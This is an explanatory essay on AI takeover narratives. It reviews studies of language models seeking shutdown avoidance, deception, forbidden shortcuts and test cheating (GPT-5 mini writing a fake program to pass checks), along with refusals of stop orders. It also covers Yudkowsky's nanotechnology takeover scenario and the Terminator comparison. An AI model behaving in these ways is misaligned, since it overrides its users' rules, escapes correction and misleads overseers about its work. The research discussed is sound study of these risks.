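Since 2025 several groups have tested whether language models pursue instrumental goals that nobody asked for. Yufei He and colleagues named their paper, *Evaluating the Paperclip Maximizer* (2025), after the story. Their test, InstrumentalEval, has 76 written scenarios about behaviour such as a model avoiding shutdown, copying itself, hiding unwanted actions and deceiving people. A model describes what it would do in each scenario, and in later studies that use the test, a second model judges the answer. The researchers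 ask in their subtitle whether reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding it, makes language models more likely to pursue such goals.

Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026), in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, studied that question using OLMo-3-7B-Think, an open model whose developers published versions from many points in its training. After the model had learned from example answers, the judge found instrumental behaviour in 19 of the 76 scenarios. The number rose to 29 once the model had also learned which answers people prefer. It peaked at 35 early in reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics and code, and fell to 9 by the end. A larger model from the same family started at 36 per cent and ended at 22 per cent.

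This is some evidence against the idea that more reinforcement learning always produces more of this behaviour. But the training rewarded correct answers to short problems, and Alparslan and colleagues note that this gives a model little direct reason to gather resources or avoid shutdown. The height of the peak is also doubtful, because a second judge agreed with the first on only 55 per cent of the answers there.

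A bigger difficulty is that some scenarios come close to instructing the AI to behave this way. In one, the AI is helping to organize a climate conference that influential sceptics plan to attend. The prompt contains a request for the AI's plan, including any steps "that humans may not immediately notice". An answer with such steps may show only that the model follows instructions.

Hoscilowicz (2026), in *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs*, tested models from the Qwen3 family on the same 76 scenarios, with different short instructions added to the end of each prompt. One 30-billion-parameter model showed these tendencies at a rate of 82 per cent when told to put uninterrupted completion of the task first, and 3 per cent when told to be transparent and accept being overridden. A paperclip maximizer would resist any attempt to change its goal, so a model whose behaviour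 changes this much in response to a sentence or two is very unlike one. The result is less reassuring about misuse, because anyone can add the instruction that raises the rate.

Hoscilowicz also tested the raw version of the same model, which had learned from text but had not been trained to follow instructions. Even with the restraining instruction, its rate was 25 per cent. This suggests much of the restraint comes from later training rather than from human text, although raw models are bad at following any instructions.

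Giving a model a goal in the prompt also makes it much more likely to scheme. In *SchemeArena* (2026), four models schemed in 74 to 81 per cent of cases when they had an explicit long-term goal, and in 22 to 32 per cent when they had neither a goal nor any added pressure.

### Watching what they do

Tests in which models carry out tasks on a computer have found much lower rates. *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) gave ten models seven realistic office computing jobs, each with an official procedure and a tempting shortcut, such as covering a budget shortfall by taking credits from another team. The researchers varied conditions such as whether the rules allowed the shortcut, whether it was useful, and whether the official procedure worked. Software then checked what the models had done.

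The models took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs (5.1 per cent), including some in which the rules allowed it. Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of the 86 cases, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 had none. Blocking the official route raised the number from 4 in 210 runs to 37 in 210, but telling the models that the task was critical made no difference. When the rules allowed the shortcut, models took it less often if it was useless. This fits the basic idea of instrumental convergence, on a very small scale.

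The study is also relevant to the difference between understanding and caring. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues reviewed the 86 cases and confirmed 83 as shortcuts taken for the sake of the task. In 74 of these the model had tried the official route first, and in 69 it had opened the relevant policy, or another document stating the limits, before acting. The researchers didn't test whether the models had understood what they opened, but ignorance of the rules is a poor explanation for most of these cases. When the budget shortfall had no official solution, one model moved the credits and noted that the finance department would sort it out later, while GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the job unfinished.

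Misunderstanding does explain some of the more alarming results. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which models often sabotaged their own shutdown, and a follow-up analysis that attributed much of this to ambiguous instructions. In their own runs, they found no direct evidence of coherent planning against users. But their tasks were short and simulated, and they would not have noticed if a model suspected a test without writing down its suspicion.

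In *SysAdmin*, Azarm, Wei and Nambiar (2026) put seven models in charge of a simulated Linux computer for 2,800 tasks. They checked whether the models took more access or resources than a task needed, hid what they were doing, or resisted being stopped. After human reviewers corrected an AI judge's mistakes, the models' rates of this behaviour ranged from zero to about 5.6 per cent. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest rate, which the researchers think was partly due to confusion, because the model kept starting jobs that nobody had assigned yet. The reviewers checked only a sample of the runs that the judge had cleared, so the low rates depend partly on an assumption about the rest.

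Some models also refused a genuine order to abandon their work, which Azarm and colleagues counted separately. Claude Opus 4.6 rejected 60 to 70 per cent of these orders as attempts to trick it. This was partly excusable because the orders arrived as ordinary user messages, and the researchers had no way to send official ones mid-session. Such a refusal looks like resistance to control, but the model may have been trying to protect its legitimate operators.

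Cheating on the tests that checked the work was a clearer failure. GPT-5.2 scored about four times as high for this as for seeking power, and GPT-5 mini about eleven times as high. In one case GPT-5 mini could not build a piece of software, so it read the test to find out what the checks required and wrote a fake program to pass them. Nobody was in danger, but the model served its users badly because it could work out how they would judge its work.

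## Nanotechnology that kills everyone at once: from grey goo to "diamondoid bacteria"

The paperclip story gives a machine a reason to harm people but no way to defeat those who try to stop it. For years, the method Yudkowsky usually proposed was molecular nanotechnology. In his best-known version, microscopic robots spread unnoticed around the world and then kill everyone at the same moment. Chemists and physicists had already argued over a similar story about runaway machines, Eric Drexler's "grey goo", and the dispute did lasting damage to the reputation of his ideas.

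### Grey goo

K. Eric Drexler, an American engineer, popularized the word "nanotechnology" with his book *Engines of Creation* (1986). He used the name "assemblers" for proposed machines that would build things molecule by molecule, and warned that some might escape control because they could copy themselves. In the scenario he called grey goo, artificial "bacteria" tougher than real ones "could spread like blowing pollen, replicate swiftly, and reduce the biosphere to dust" within days. Robert Freitas, another nanotechnology theorist, quotes this warning in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy* (2000).

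The fear comes from the arithmetic of doubling. Suppose a machine weighs a trillionth of a gram, about as much as a bacterium, and copies itself every twenty minutes, as some gut bacteria do when food is plentiful. After a day, one machine would have become nearly 5,000 tonnes of them. After two days, they would outweigh the Earth more than 3,000 times over. Real bacteria never come close to this because they run out of food, so the danger depends less on how fast the machines could multiply than on whether they could feed on almost anything.

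Drexler gave grey goo only two paragraphs and a footnote, according to Nanowerk's *Gray Goo*, but the magazine *Omni* brought it to a wide audience the same year. Michael Crichton later based his novel *Prey* (2002) on it, and Prince Charles voiced concerns about nanotechnology. Physics World blamed the scenario for much of the public's doubt about nanotechnology, and added that many scientists thought Drexler's tiny robots too absurd to consider. Kevin Ausman, who ran a nanotechnology centre at Rice University, said in *Support for nanobots shrinking* (2003) that nobody had even "the beginning of a coherent plan" for building such robots, though he would not rule anything out for the 22nd or 23rd century.

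The chemist Richard Smalley, a Nobel laureate and a leading advocate of public spending on nanotechnology, thought assemblers were physically impossible and feared that frightening talk about them would make the field lose its public support. *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) introduced an exchange of letters between Smalley and Drexler. Smalley had argued that an assembler would need many tiny fingers to control all the atoms in a reaction, and that these would be too fat to fit and too sticky to let go. Drexler answered that his designs had no such fingers and would hold whole molecules in position to react, much as enzymes do.

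Smalley replied that enzymes work only in water, and that nobody can make steel or a silicon crystal that way. Drexler said that his factories would contain no enzymes either, just computers, conveyors and positioning devices. In the last letter, Smalley wrote that pushing two molecules together no more guarantees the right reaction than pushing a boy and a girl together makes them fall in love. He suspected that only "a very, very short list" of reactions would work reliably. Neither man persuaded the other or had an experiment to support his position.

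### What the story cost Drexler

In late 2003 Congress passed a law that was to raise federal spending on nanotechnology past a billion dollars a year by 2008. An earlier version called for a study of whether "molecular manufacturing", Drexler's later name for his idea, could work. The New Atlantis, a journal on technology and society, reported in 2004 that the drafters had replaced this late in the process with a study of "molecular self-assembly", which chemists had already achieved. An official of the NanoBusiness Alliance, an industry group, admitted to a reporter that the group had approached Senator John McCain's staff to get the original study removed. The group's president still mocked the people who complained, calling them "denizens of their mom's basements" who imagined a "devious cabal".

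The New Atlantis sided with Drexler and claimed that nobody had sustained a scientific case against him. That was generous, since nobody had built anything that vindicated him either. But it was fair in its main point, that if the idea was nonsense, a study would have been a cheap way to show it.

In June 2004 Drexler and Chris Phoenix published "Safe Exponential Manufacturing", which played down the original scenario. They argued that a factory the size of a desktop printer could make the parts for another factory while taking instructions from an outside computer. This would be simpler and more efficient than a machine that could survive and multiply by itself, so nobody would have a reason to do the hard engineering a runaway replicator needs. Their machines would also need pure, simple ingredients such as acetylene, and could not use the mixture of molecules in living things.

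Newspapers covered the paper as a retreat. *Nanotech guru turns back on 'goo'* (Rincon, 2004) reported that Drexler had "backed away" from his famous claim but still considered the scenario "well within the realm of physical law". He now thought the greater danger was people deliberately making new kinds of weapons. Later, Gizmodo's *When the world ends, will you be covered in grey goo?* said "a lot of people" believed grey goo would end the world, then quoted the passage about ingredients to reassure readers that it wouldn't, at least in their lifetimes.

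Drexler (2004), in *You have been 'grey gooed'*, explained that he had sketched a worst case because he feared people would be too taken with the benefits of nanotechnology to think about its risks. He had not expected swarms of "nanobugs" to dominate the public's idea of nanotechnology. He still thought he was right to warn people, but he wished he had picked a less catchy name than "grey goo", and suggested "deliberately engineered dangerous self-replication". He also wished he had described desktop factories sooner, because a bulky machine with a fan and small rubber feet would have been harder to fear.

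Drexler's own branch of research suffered most. Nanotechnology in the broader sense, which came to include new materials for sunscreens and stain-resistant trousers, was still funded. In *Nanotechnology* (2004), Drexler accused the leaders of the funding coalition of narrowing the word's meaning to exclude his original vision, partly because they feared that public alarm would threaten their grants. He had an obvious interest in saying so, and Smalley would have had chemical objections even if nobody had heard of grey goo. But the industry's lobbying against a feasibility study suggests that embarrassment also played a part.

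By 2008, in *No gooey nonsense*, Drexler was saying that he hadn't exactly hinted at grey goo scenarios, which he called "popular fantasies" that grew from "a few quite different statements" in his book. This is hard to reconcile with the book's passage about omnivorous bacteria that turn the biosphere to dust.

### Proteins by email

Phoenix and Drexler's reassurance depended on human motives and skill. A superintelligence might have a reason to build a replicator that no person would want, and might solve engineering problems that people could not. Yudkowsky's story has a superintelligence invent nanotechnology, whereas Bostrom had hoped in 2003 that one would protect humanity from it.

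Yudkowsky had been telling the story for years by about 2013, when he called it "the concrete illustration I often use". This version is about how an AI gains power in the physical world, and nobody dies in it. Looking for the fastest way, the AI works out how proteins fold, emails an order to a laboratory that makes biological molecules for customers, and uses what comes back to build a very simple molecular machine. That machine makes a better one, and after a few rounds the AI has full molecular nanotechnology. It then no longer needs to earn money or wait for people to sell it things.

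The earliest known use of the phrase "diamondoid bacteria" is in a Twitter post of 15 September 2021. Yudkowsky then used it in "AGI Ruin" (2022), a post on why he expected advanced AI to kill everyone. In his scenario, the AI again starts with proteins ordered by email and ends with machines that run on sunlight and multiply in the air. The machines get into people's blood, wait, and strike at a set time. Yudkowsky wrote that losing to such an opponent would be at least as deadly as a world in which everybody "suddenly falls over dead within the same second".

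Some of this came from Freitas, who pointed out in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy* that replicators living in the air would have trouble finding the rarer elements. He thought it theoretically possible, though very difficult, to build them almost entirely from carbon, hydrogen, oxygen and nitrogen, which air contains. Yudkowsky's bacteria use the same four elements.

Yudkowsky presented the plan as a lower bound on what a superintelligence could do, and he expected a real one to find something better. He was therefore claiming that the plan could work, though not predicting that a superintelligence would use it. If diamondoid bacteria can't be built, that claim is wrong, even if a superintelligence could kill everyone some other way.

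This story is presented as a lower bound, so it has to be feasible. Evidence from chemists therefore matters more to it than to the paperclip story, which was an illustration and only had to be understandable.

### A search for the science

In 2023 a computational physicist who writes under the name titotal searched for research on diamondoid bacteria. Google Scholar had no matches for the phrase, and a general web search found only Yudkowsky and people quoting him. The physicist guessed that the phrase was poetic licence and called it very unwise, because readers would think it was a scientific term, find nothing when they looked it up, and assume the writer was making things up. Another forum user thought this a little unfair, because Yudkowsky had invented only the name, and Drexler and others had long proposed robots made of diamond-like material.

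Scientists had studied that proposal under the name "diamondoid mechanosynthesis". To most chemists, diamondoids are hydrocarbons whose carbon atoms form small, very strong cages. Mechanosynthesis means making molecules by pushing their parts together in exact positions, instead of mixing them and letting them collide. Freitas and his colleague Ralph Merkle led the Nanofactory Collaboration, which started work on this in the early 2000s. The group planned to make the process work once, then build complex structures, then make many at a time, and finally build a factory that could copy itself. They hoped to finish the first three stages by 2023 and to have factories on sale by 2030.

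Nearly everyone in the group worked on theory. One of their papers simulated the most basic step, in which a tool places a pair of carbon atoms on a diamond surface and withdraws. A tool this small can't grip and release the pair, so it has to bond to it and then break that bond without breaking the new one between the pair and the surface. titotal compared this to a bricklayer who glues a hand to each brick, glues the brick to the wall, and rips the hand away.

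In the simulation, the carbon pair bonded easily to the surface. But when the tool pulled back, removing the pair took less energy than leaving it there. Placement failed four times out of five with a germanium tip and every time with a silicon one. The tools could also fuse if they touched, or pick up hydrogen from one another, and either would make them useless. A later paper reported that the germanium tip worked every time in a more advanced simulation. titotal thought this very unlikely but admitted not knowing the method well enough to judge it. The carbon pair's sticking to the tool closely resembles Smalley's "sticky fingers" problem, although Drexler was right that nobody had proposed the kind of fingers Smalley described.

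Only one team tried any of this in a laboratory. Its leader, the physicist Philip Moriarty of the University of Nottingham, had criticized Drexler's ideas in detail in a 2004 debate but thought the research was worth doing. The work began in 2008. After ten months on diamond, the team had only a few poor images of the surface, and it switched to silicon.

The mundane obstacle was that the extremely fine tip researchers use to image such surfaces keeps losing its shape. On silicon they can restore it by pushing it gently into the sample, but diamond is too hard for that, so they have to repeatedly move the tip to a piece of metal, repair it there and bring it back. Without a clear image, they could not have checked whether an atom was in the right place. The team did make a tiny switch on silicon that a tip could flip mechanically. This is an impressive result, but the switch does not build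 anything.

When titotal asked about Yudkowsky's scenario, Moriarty answered that "We are a long, long, loooong way" from it. He said IBM researchers had used a probe to spell their company's name in xenon atoms 33 years earlier, but nobody had yet used one to assemble even a crude three-dimensional structure. titotal guessed that molecular nanotechnology would take at least another 60 years at the current rate of research, if it ever worked. The physicist also defended the abandoned project as honest science, and was more hopeful about machines made from DNA, since living cells prove that something similar can work.

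One small, underfunded project that gave up after ten months of work on diamond is weak evidence that diamondoid machines are impossible, and titotal didn't claim they were. It is much better evidence that nobody had shown they were possible. That is a problem for a lower bound, because anyone who asserts one has to give some reason to think the plan would work.

### A million superintelligences

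Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, replied that titotal had missed the main point. He accepted that ordinary human science would probably not achieve molecular nanotechnology within our lifetimes, but he wanted to know whether a million superintelligences could do it in a few years. He and titotal both gave probabilities.

| Claim | Kokotajlo | titotal |
|---|---|---|
| A self-copying, general-purpose factory made of diamondoid is possible in principle | About 80% | 0 to 10% |
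| Something of the kind is possible in some material | About 95% | Above 95% for something self-copying and "more impressive" than bacteria, with no idea how much more |
| A million superintelligences could build it within a few years | About 50% | Probably not; no figure |
| It would be made of diamondoid | About 5% | No figure |

Kokotajlo cheerfully admitted that he had made up the 50 per cent figure, and said that titotal's numbers looked no better founded. Even so, the table shows that they disagreed about how much a very large and very clever workforce could speed up laboratory work. Both thought that evolution had not exhausted the possibilities, and neither expected machines made of diamond.

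Kokotajlo argued that a galaxy full of superintelligences with a million years to work would surely develop this kind of nanotechnology if it was possible at all, and that a million superintelligences on Earth differed from this case only in degree. Nobody knows how much more research is needed, so he spread his uncertainty over many powers of ten. A million superintelligences could do vastly more research than humanity has done, so he thought they would have a fair chance of doing enough.

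titotal thought that the galaxy was misleading. A galaxy has room for a planet of laboratories and a planet of computers, whereas an AI on Earth would have to get its experiments done before it had taken over. If it used human laboratories, it would have to wait for people to order parts and prepare samples. If it wanted automated ones, people would have to build them first, which would probably take more than a few years. Somebody might also tell the authorities. Kokotajlo replied that people could work much faster if they only followed instructions, and that an obedient country might build automated laboratories in a year or two. He added that nanotechnology might arrive only after an AI had taken over. titotal answered that it could then hardly be the weapon that defeated humanity.

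Near the end, Kokotajlo argued that someone reasoning like titotal in 1600 would have declared cars and aeroplanes impossible. titotal replied that someone in 1600 who said flying machines were at least a hundred years away would have been right. Kokotajlo answered that research moves far faster now, so a hundred years then might correspond to about three today.

I don't expect either of them to settle this by argument, because they disagree about how far planning can replace experiments, and nobody has had a million superintelligences to test this with. But Kokotajlo's own estimates count against the story as Yudkowsky told it. He thought the diamond was probably wrong and gave the rest an even chance of being feasible, on a favourable assumption about the number of machines. An even chance is enough to worry about, but people who offer a lower bound usually mean something more certain.

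### "Covalently bonded" bacteria

Yudkowsky joined the discussion and wrote that he had mostly switched to saying "covalently bonded" bacteria. He said the word "diamondoid" made people "panic" because nobody knows how to assemble diamond mechanically.

titotal thought the new name was "significantly worse". Covalent bonds, in which atoms share electrons, are the commonest bonds in organic chemistry, and every living bacterium is full of them. Anyone who looked up covalently bonded bacteria would find bacteria. Kokotajlo asked whether "some sort of super-powerful nanofactory-like thing" would do instead. titotal vastly preferred this, because it described what Yudkowsky believed without sounding like an established technical term.

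The idea behind the bad label is reasonable. The atoms along a protein's chain are covalently bonded, but much weaker forces hold the folded chain in shape. Yudkowsky has compared it to spaghetti held together by static cling. He thinks that evolution missed stronger designs that are physically possible, and that something could live, move and repair itself while being as strong as diamond. titotal, a physicist, took him to mean that such machines would have strong bonds where cells have weak ones, and objected that weak bonds are often an advantage because a machine that builds things has to be able to let go of them.

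Another forum writer made a broader version of this objection in 2023. Building with chosen molecules requires parts that can bend to grip them, but such parts shake violently at ordinary temperatures, so a rigid arm can't place anything precisely. The parts also need water to keep from clumping. A machine that can't take diamond apart at low temperatures would struggle to open a diamond shell and divide. The writer argued that an engineer who solved these problems would end up with an ordinary living cell with some useless extra machinery attached.

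Readers replied that some of these problems might disappear if a designer changed several things at once. One suggested using living cells for growth and dry machines for products that cells can't make. Another complained that the post made so many separate points, each needing an expert to judge it, that hardly anyone on the forum could tell whether it was right. Most people who hear the original story about diamondoid bacteria can't check the chemistry either, so they have to decide how far to trust the person telling it.

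### Ridicule and an early forecast

The philosopher Émile Torres, a prominent critic of the effective altruism movement, called the diamondoid bacteria story "patently ridiculous" and gave it as a reason to dismiss AI risk. Joe Carlsmith, who takes the risk very seriously, listed diamondoid bacteria alongside paperclips and whirling knives as the kind of talk that had made AI risk feel unreal to him. Carlsmith's reaction may be more useful to people who tell these stories, because he could find the details hard to take seriously and still ask whether the argument held up without them. Nielsen (2025) similarly complains in *ASI existential risk* that many people who find a rogue superintelligence implausible have wrongly dismissed the whole danger from such powerful technology.

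Yudkowsky's record on nanotechnology gave sceptics a better argument than ridicule. In 1999 he noted that Drexler had been predicting its arrival around 2015, and wrote that his own guess "would be no later than 2010". That forecast failed. He was about twenty at the time, and has since asked readers to treat anything he wrote in 2001 or earlier as the work of a different person with the same name. That is a fair request when judging his present opinions, but he had followed the field closely and still badly misjudged how hard the engineering would be, which is a reason to trust his later confidence in the same technology somewhat less.

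The mistaken 1999 guess is an imperfect guide to AI forecasts, because nanotechnology of Drexler's kind never got past its first step, while AI systems have improved very quickly. Anyone who cites the guess as evidence against a forecast about superintelligence should also explain why the two technologies have progressed so differently.

### What better AI changes

The early steps of Yudkowsky's story now look more plausible. Critics used to doubt that even a superintelligence could work out how proteins fold. In 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted the shapes of many proteins about as accurately as laboratory methods could measure them, and Yudkowsky wrote in "AGI Ruin" that he had heard this objection less often since. Researchers then moved from predicting proteins to designing them. In 2025 David Baker's laboratory at the University of Washington reported enzymes designed from scratch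 with the help of AI. The same year, Brian Hie and colleagues in California used AI to write whole genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, and some of the viruses worked. These viruses can't multiply without a living host, so they are still far from a free-living machine.

All of this is wet biology, made of the same floppy molecules that cells use. It makes the beginning of the story more believable but adds little support for the diamond at the end, where researchers were stuck on blunt tips and tools that didn't release what they held.

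AI may help there too. When titotal wrote in 2023, AI helped the physicist's own research mainly with some programming and paperwork. AI systems now do far more of the work in many fields, so an estimate of 60 years "at the current rate of research" is much less reliable. Moriarty has suggested using machine learning to prepare tips and position atoms, which is close to what his team failed to do on diamond. But somebody still has to make the samples and run the experiments, and a careful simulation can occupy a supercomputer for weeks. Faster thinking speeds up this work only by reducing the number of attempts needed.

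Some people who worry about AI takeover have dropped diamondoid machines from their scenarios. One forum user, who had followed Freitas and Merkle's work since the 1990s, was relieved that Yudkowsky's 2025 book with Soares no longer made exotic nanotechnology the main threat. This user thought engineered biology a likelier route because it would work with the physics of very small things rather than against it. But molecular nanotechnology would have given the AI a weapon and an industry in one step, while engineered biology offers no obvious way to make computer chips. An AI that killed everyone with a disease would still need something to keep the power stations and chip factories running. Robots might do this, but people would probably notice someone building that many.

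## The Terminator: rejected as a comparison, then used as a dismissal

The people who came up with paperclips and diamondoid bacteria wanted to explain a danger, and most of them have tried to get rid of the comparison to The Terminator. In James Cameron's 1984 Hollywood film, an American defence network called Skynet starts a nuclear war to exterminate humanity. It later sends a human-looking robot back in time to kill the mother of the man who will lead the resistance.

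Most people have seen a film about AI. *Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic* (2020) cites a 2016 CBS News survey in which only 19 per cent of respondents had seen none of several such films, including *The Terminator*. Politicians also bring up Skynet, as US Vice-President JD Vance did in September 2026, and anyone who warns of an AI takeover can expect to be asked whether they mean Skynet.

### Who said no, and what they meant

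skluug, a pseudonymous writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, collected some of the denials in 2022. In a 2018 podcast with Yudkowsky, the writer Sam Harris wanted to "close the door" on what he called a cartoon fear, that AIs would spontaneously become malicious and attack in robot armies. Yudkowsky said that people on all sides were annoyed with journalists who put the Terminator on every article about the subject. Nobody sensible, he added, thought that computer chips would break the laws of physics in order to acquire a wish to be nasty to people. In the transcript, MIRI's *Sam Harris and Eliezer Yudkowsky on "AI: Racing Toward the Brink"* (2018), he also complains about "Hollywood movie plots" in which somebody tells an AI to make money or end all war, because the script needs somebody to be stupid.

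In March 2021, on *An A.I. wrote this title*, an episode of the podcast The Weeds, the host Matt Yglesias played a clip from *Terminator 2* and asked the Vox journalist Kelsey Piper whether the danger was "for real". Piper answered that AI risk didn't look much like the film, and that stories about robots with a deep loathing for humanity had damaged serious work on it. She thought the cigarette company Philip Morris was a better comparison. That comparison helps explain why a company might keep selling something harmful, but it leaves out a feature peculiar to an AI takeover, which is that the product itself makes plans.

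Future of Life Institute's *The Top Myths About Advanced AI* gives the fullest version of the denial. The institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from powerful technologies, finds three mistakes in the usual newspaper story about a robot uprising:

- **Consciousness.** A driverless car that hits you does the same damage whether or not it has experiences.
- **Evil.** People who flood an anthill to build a dam don't hate ants.
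- **Robots.** A superintelligence could do great harm with only an internet connection, for instance by making money and paying people who didn't know what they were working on.

BBC News' *Why Terminator* (2019), which came out in the same week as the film *Terminator: Dark Fate*, featured researchers with a different complaint. Edward Grefenstette, then at Facebook, said of uncontrollable, all-powerful AI, "that's not going to happen". Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, said that the best systems of the day could not even control the body of a mouse, and worried more about surveillance, warfare and inequality. Joanna Bryson of the University of Bath said that AI was already helping people to destroy democracies.

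So "it isn't like *The Terminator*" can mean that the film misdescribes a real danger, that the danger is imaginary, or that other dangers matter more. A listener who hears only that sentence can't tell which is meant and will probably take it as reassurance, which Harris and Piper didn't intend.

The argument that AI is too weak to take over has also become less convincing. Grefenstette argued that AI was progressing only at very specific skills in controlled settings, but that stopped being true when general-purpose language models arrived. Bengio has changed his mind, and VICE's *Terminator Got the AI Takeover Wrong* now lists him among those who think AI could end humanity.

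### The film and the argument, point by point

| | In the films | In the argument about takeover |
|---|---|---|
| Motive | Skynet sees people as a threat, and fights back when they try to switch it off | An AI pursues some goal, and people are in the way or might stop it |
| Consciousness | Skynet becomes "self-aware" | Makes no difference |
| How it gets power | The government puts it in charge of strategic defence | It acquires power, or people hand it over |
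| Bodies | Human-shaped robots with guns | None needed |
| The fight | A long war that people can win | A far more capable opponent, so perhaps no war at all |
| Time travel | Drives the plot | None |

Time travel is the silliest part of the comparison and the easiest to discard. As skluug says, nobody who asks whether AI risk is like *The Terminator* is asking about cyborgs from the future.

The denials got Skynet's motive wrong. In the films, it acts in self-defense, not out of hatred. A character in the first film explains that Skynet "saw all people as a threat" and decided in a microsecond to exterminate them. In the second film, Skynet fights back when its panicked operators try to shut it down. skluug suspects that critics are remembering *The Matrix*, in which a machine gives an angry speech calling humanity a plague.

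skluug calls Skynet's behaviour instrumental convergence, which is nearly right. Omohundro's chess robot stays on in order to play chess, but neither of these explanations mentions anything that Skynet wants to survive *for*. HAL 9000, the ship's computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, is a closer match. On skluug's reading, HAL turns on the crew because they discuss shutting it down, which it thinks would endanger the mission.

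The films depart furthest from the argument in their portrayal of the fight. Skynet never does anything especially clever, presumably because there would be no film if people had no chance. The real worry is therefore, as skluug puts it, "worse than Terminator". Stuart Armstrong, a researcher on AI risk, made the same point with a joke at the start of his book *Smarter Than Us*. A Terminator machine-guns a university IT department to get at a rival AI, a program on a small laptop. Before it can fire the last bullet, a message on the screen offers to help the Terminator's master if it spares the program.

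### The case for saying yes

skluug would have answered Yglesias's question by saying that it was all for real except the time travel. The argument needs only two premises, that people may build AI more powerful than themselves and that the AI may not share their goals. Screenwriters find the plot plausible for the same reasons.

skluug also thinks that denial backfires. People find the film silly largely because a machine exterminates humanity in it. Someone who promises them that AI risk is nothing like that, and then describes a machine exterminating humanity, will sound either muddled or evasive. Even some of the supposedly quieter scenarios have this problem: Vox presented Paul Christiano's as unlike the film, and Christiano remarked that one of them "really is more like Terminator".

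The philosopher Toby Ord has described how the Hollywood films *Deep Impact* and *Armageddon* helped win political support for tracking asteroids. But astronomers had recently watched a comet hit Jupiter, so the public also had a real impact to think about. Ord was not optimistic about repeating the success with other risks.

Commenters said skluug's case had a large gap because it didn't account for the robots. The films suggest that the danger comes from metal bodies, so a viewer might conclude that AI is safe as long as nobody builds armed androids. One commenter added that for every ten minutes the films give lip service to the message, they spend three hours undermining it by repeatedly showing people winning physical fights against machines. Another pointed out that engineers and officials are busy and practical, and may think that someone who brings up a film got the worry from it.

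In a follow-up post, skluug accepted much of this. Skluug wrote that calling the denials "fundamentally dishonest" had been too idealistic, since whether one thing is "like" another is partly a matter of taste, and a short pitch can't include every qualification. Skluug called the missing discussion of killer robots the "most glaring hole", and wrote that people would ideally picture researchers working on a technical problem rather than the film's robot trampling on skulls.

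But skluug still thought the comparison could be useful. Nobody can explain orthogonality and instrumental convergence to every stranger at a party, so people need a rough version, and any rough version will resemble famous science fiction. The post also quoted Aryeh Englander, who had found that mentioning the film made the risk feel more real to listeners, and that they could easily set the time travel aside. Englander had repeated many of the standard complaints about Skynet before watching *Terminator 2*, and was embarrassed to find how close Skynet was to the actual worry.

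The two sides were mostly thinking of different listeners. skluug wanted a message for voters, who might one day have to support expensive safety research, and the critics wanted one for specialists. The comparison quite possibly helps with voters and hurts with specialists, though the people in the discussion had only personal experience as evidence.

### How often the robot appears in the news

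Many others shared Yudkowsky's annoyance with journalists. Yann LeCun, then head of AI research at Facebook, said in 2017 that the picture on an article about AI used to be the Terminator "100 percent" of the time, but that this was becoming less common. The A.V. Club's *Facebook's AI head wants us to stop worrying about Terminators* reported the remark and vehemently refused his request to stop. The BBC's article about researchers who disliked such pictures used two of them and ended by asking readers whether they would have clicked without a killer robot photo.

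Studies of the pictures in AI news have produced different results, partly because they used different sources. Zhai, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *The thousand faces of images in AI news*, used software to group news images from the website AITopics. Robots were the most common type, and their share grew between 2015 and 2019. A 2019 study by Y. Kong found people in 72 per cent of the *New York Times*'s pictures and 85 per cent of *China Daily*'s. When the newspapers tried to show AI itself, they typically used a humanoid robot.

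In the most detailed count, *More than humanoid robots and cyborgs?*, Leidecker-Sandmann, Lüders and colleagues examined 818 pictures from six national German newspapers and magazines. They compared 2019 with the year after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, and coded every visible person, robot, computer or other object.

| | 2019 | November 2022 to October 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Illustrated articles about AI | 125 | 464 |
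| Pictures | 150 | 668 |
| People, as a share of all objects | 44% | 45% |
| Robots | 16% | 7% |
| Computers and their parts | 9% | 13% |

In 2019 there was roughly one robot for every four pictures, and in the later year one for every ten. The number of robots still rose, from about 35 to 67, because the papers published much more about AI. Nearly all of the later robots were human-shaped. They seldom appeared with articles about chatbots and similar systems, and Leidecker-Sandmann and colleagues found no striking mismatch between pictures and text.

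This is good evidence against the idea that every article about AI comes with a picture of the Terminator, at least in serious German newspapers. It is less informative about articles on the risks of AI, which matter most here. *Robots and Code* examines how German quality media illustrated those risks in 2024, and describes a trend towards robots, androids and other images borrowed from science fiction. Newspapers can't photograph a future takeover the way they can photograph someone they interview.

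Picture editors and others also get such images from search engines. Makhortykh and colleagues (2021), in *Detecting race and gender bias in visual representation of AI*, found that on most engines fewer than one in ten results showed AI as non-human-like, and none of the first ten results on Google or Yandex did. But they counted drawings of a brain as "human-like", so many of these pictures probably weren't frightening.

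Maggie Mustaklem of the Oxford Internet Institute argues in the Reuters Institute's *What's wrong with the robots?* that a picture of a robot on a story about something else may confuse readers. That seems likely, and it would reinforce the mistake about metal bodies that skluug's critics complained of. But counting pictures doesn't measure what readers conclude from them.

### The robot that fetches coffee

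In September 2019 LeCun and the neuroscientist Tony Zador objected to the plot as well as the picture. They argued in Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator* that people confuse intelligence with the drive to dominate because the two went together in our own history as violent primates. In their view, intelligence is only a means to a goal. Living things have a survival instinct because natural selection gave them one, but AI "did not pass through the crucible of natural selection". Orangutans are clever and mostly solitary, and female elephants cooperate without clear hierarchies, so the urge to dominate seems to have more to do with testosterone than with intelligence.

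This is a fair objection to Skynet, but it doesn't answer the argument in the right-hand column of the table, because Omohundro and Bostrom never relied on an instinct. Their argument starts from the premise that intelligence can serve almost any goal, which LeCun and Zador also accept.

When LeCun posted the article on Facebook, with a preview picture of a robot staring at the reader, Stuart Russell replied with a model. Russell, who co-wrote the standard textbook on AI, had been making the same point for years by saying "You can't bring the coffee if you're dead." In the model, a robot is rewarded only for fetching coffee. A person nearby might switch it off, and the robot has a button that switches off the person. The best plan always includes pressing the button, although nobody has given the robot any hatred, wish for power or survival instinct.

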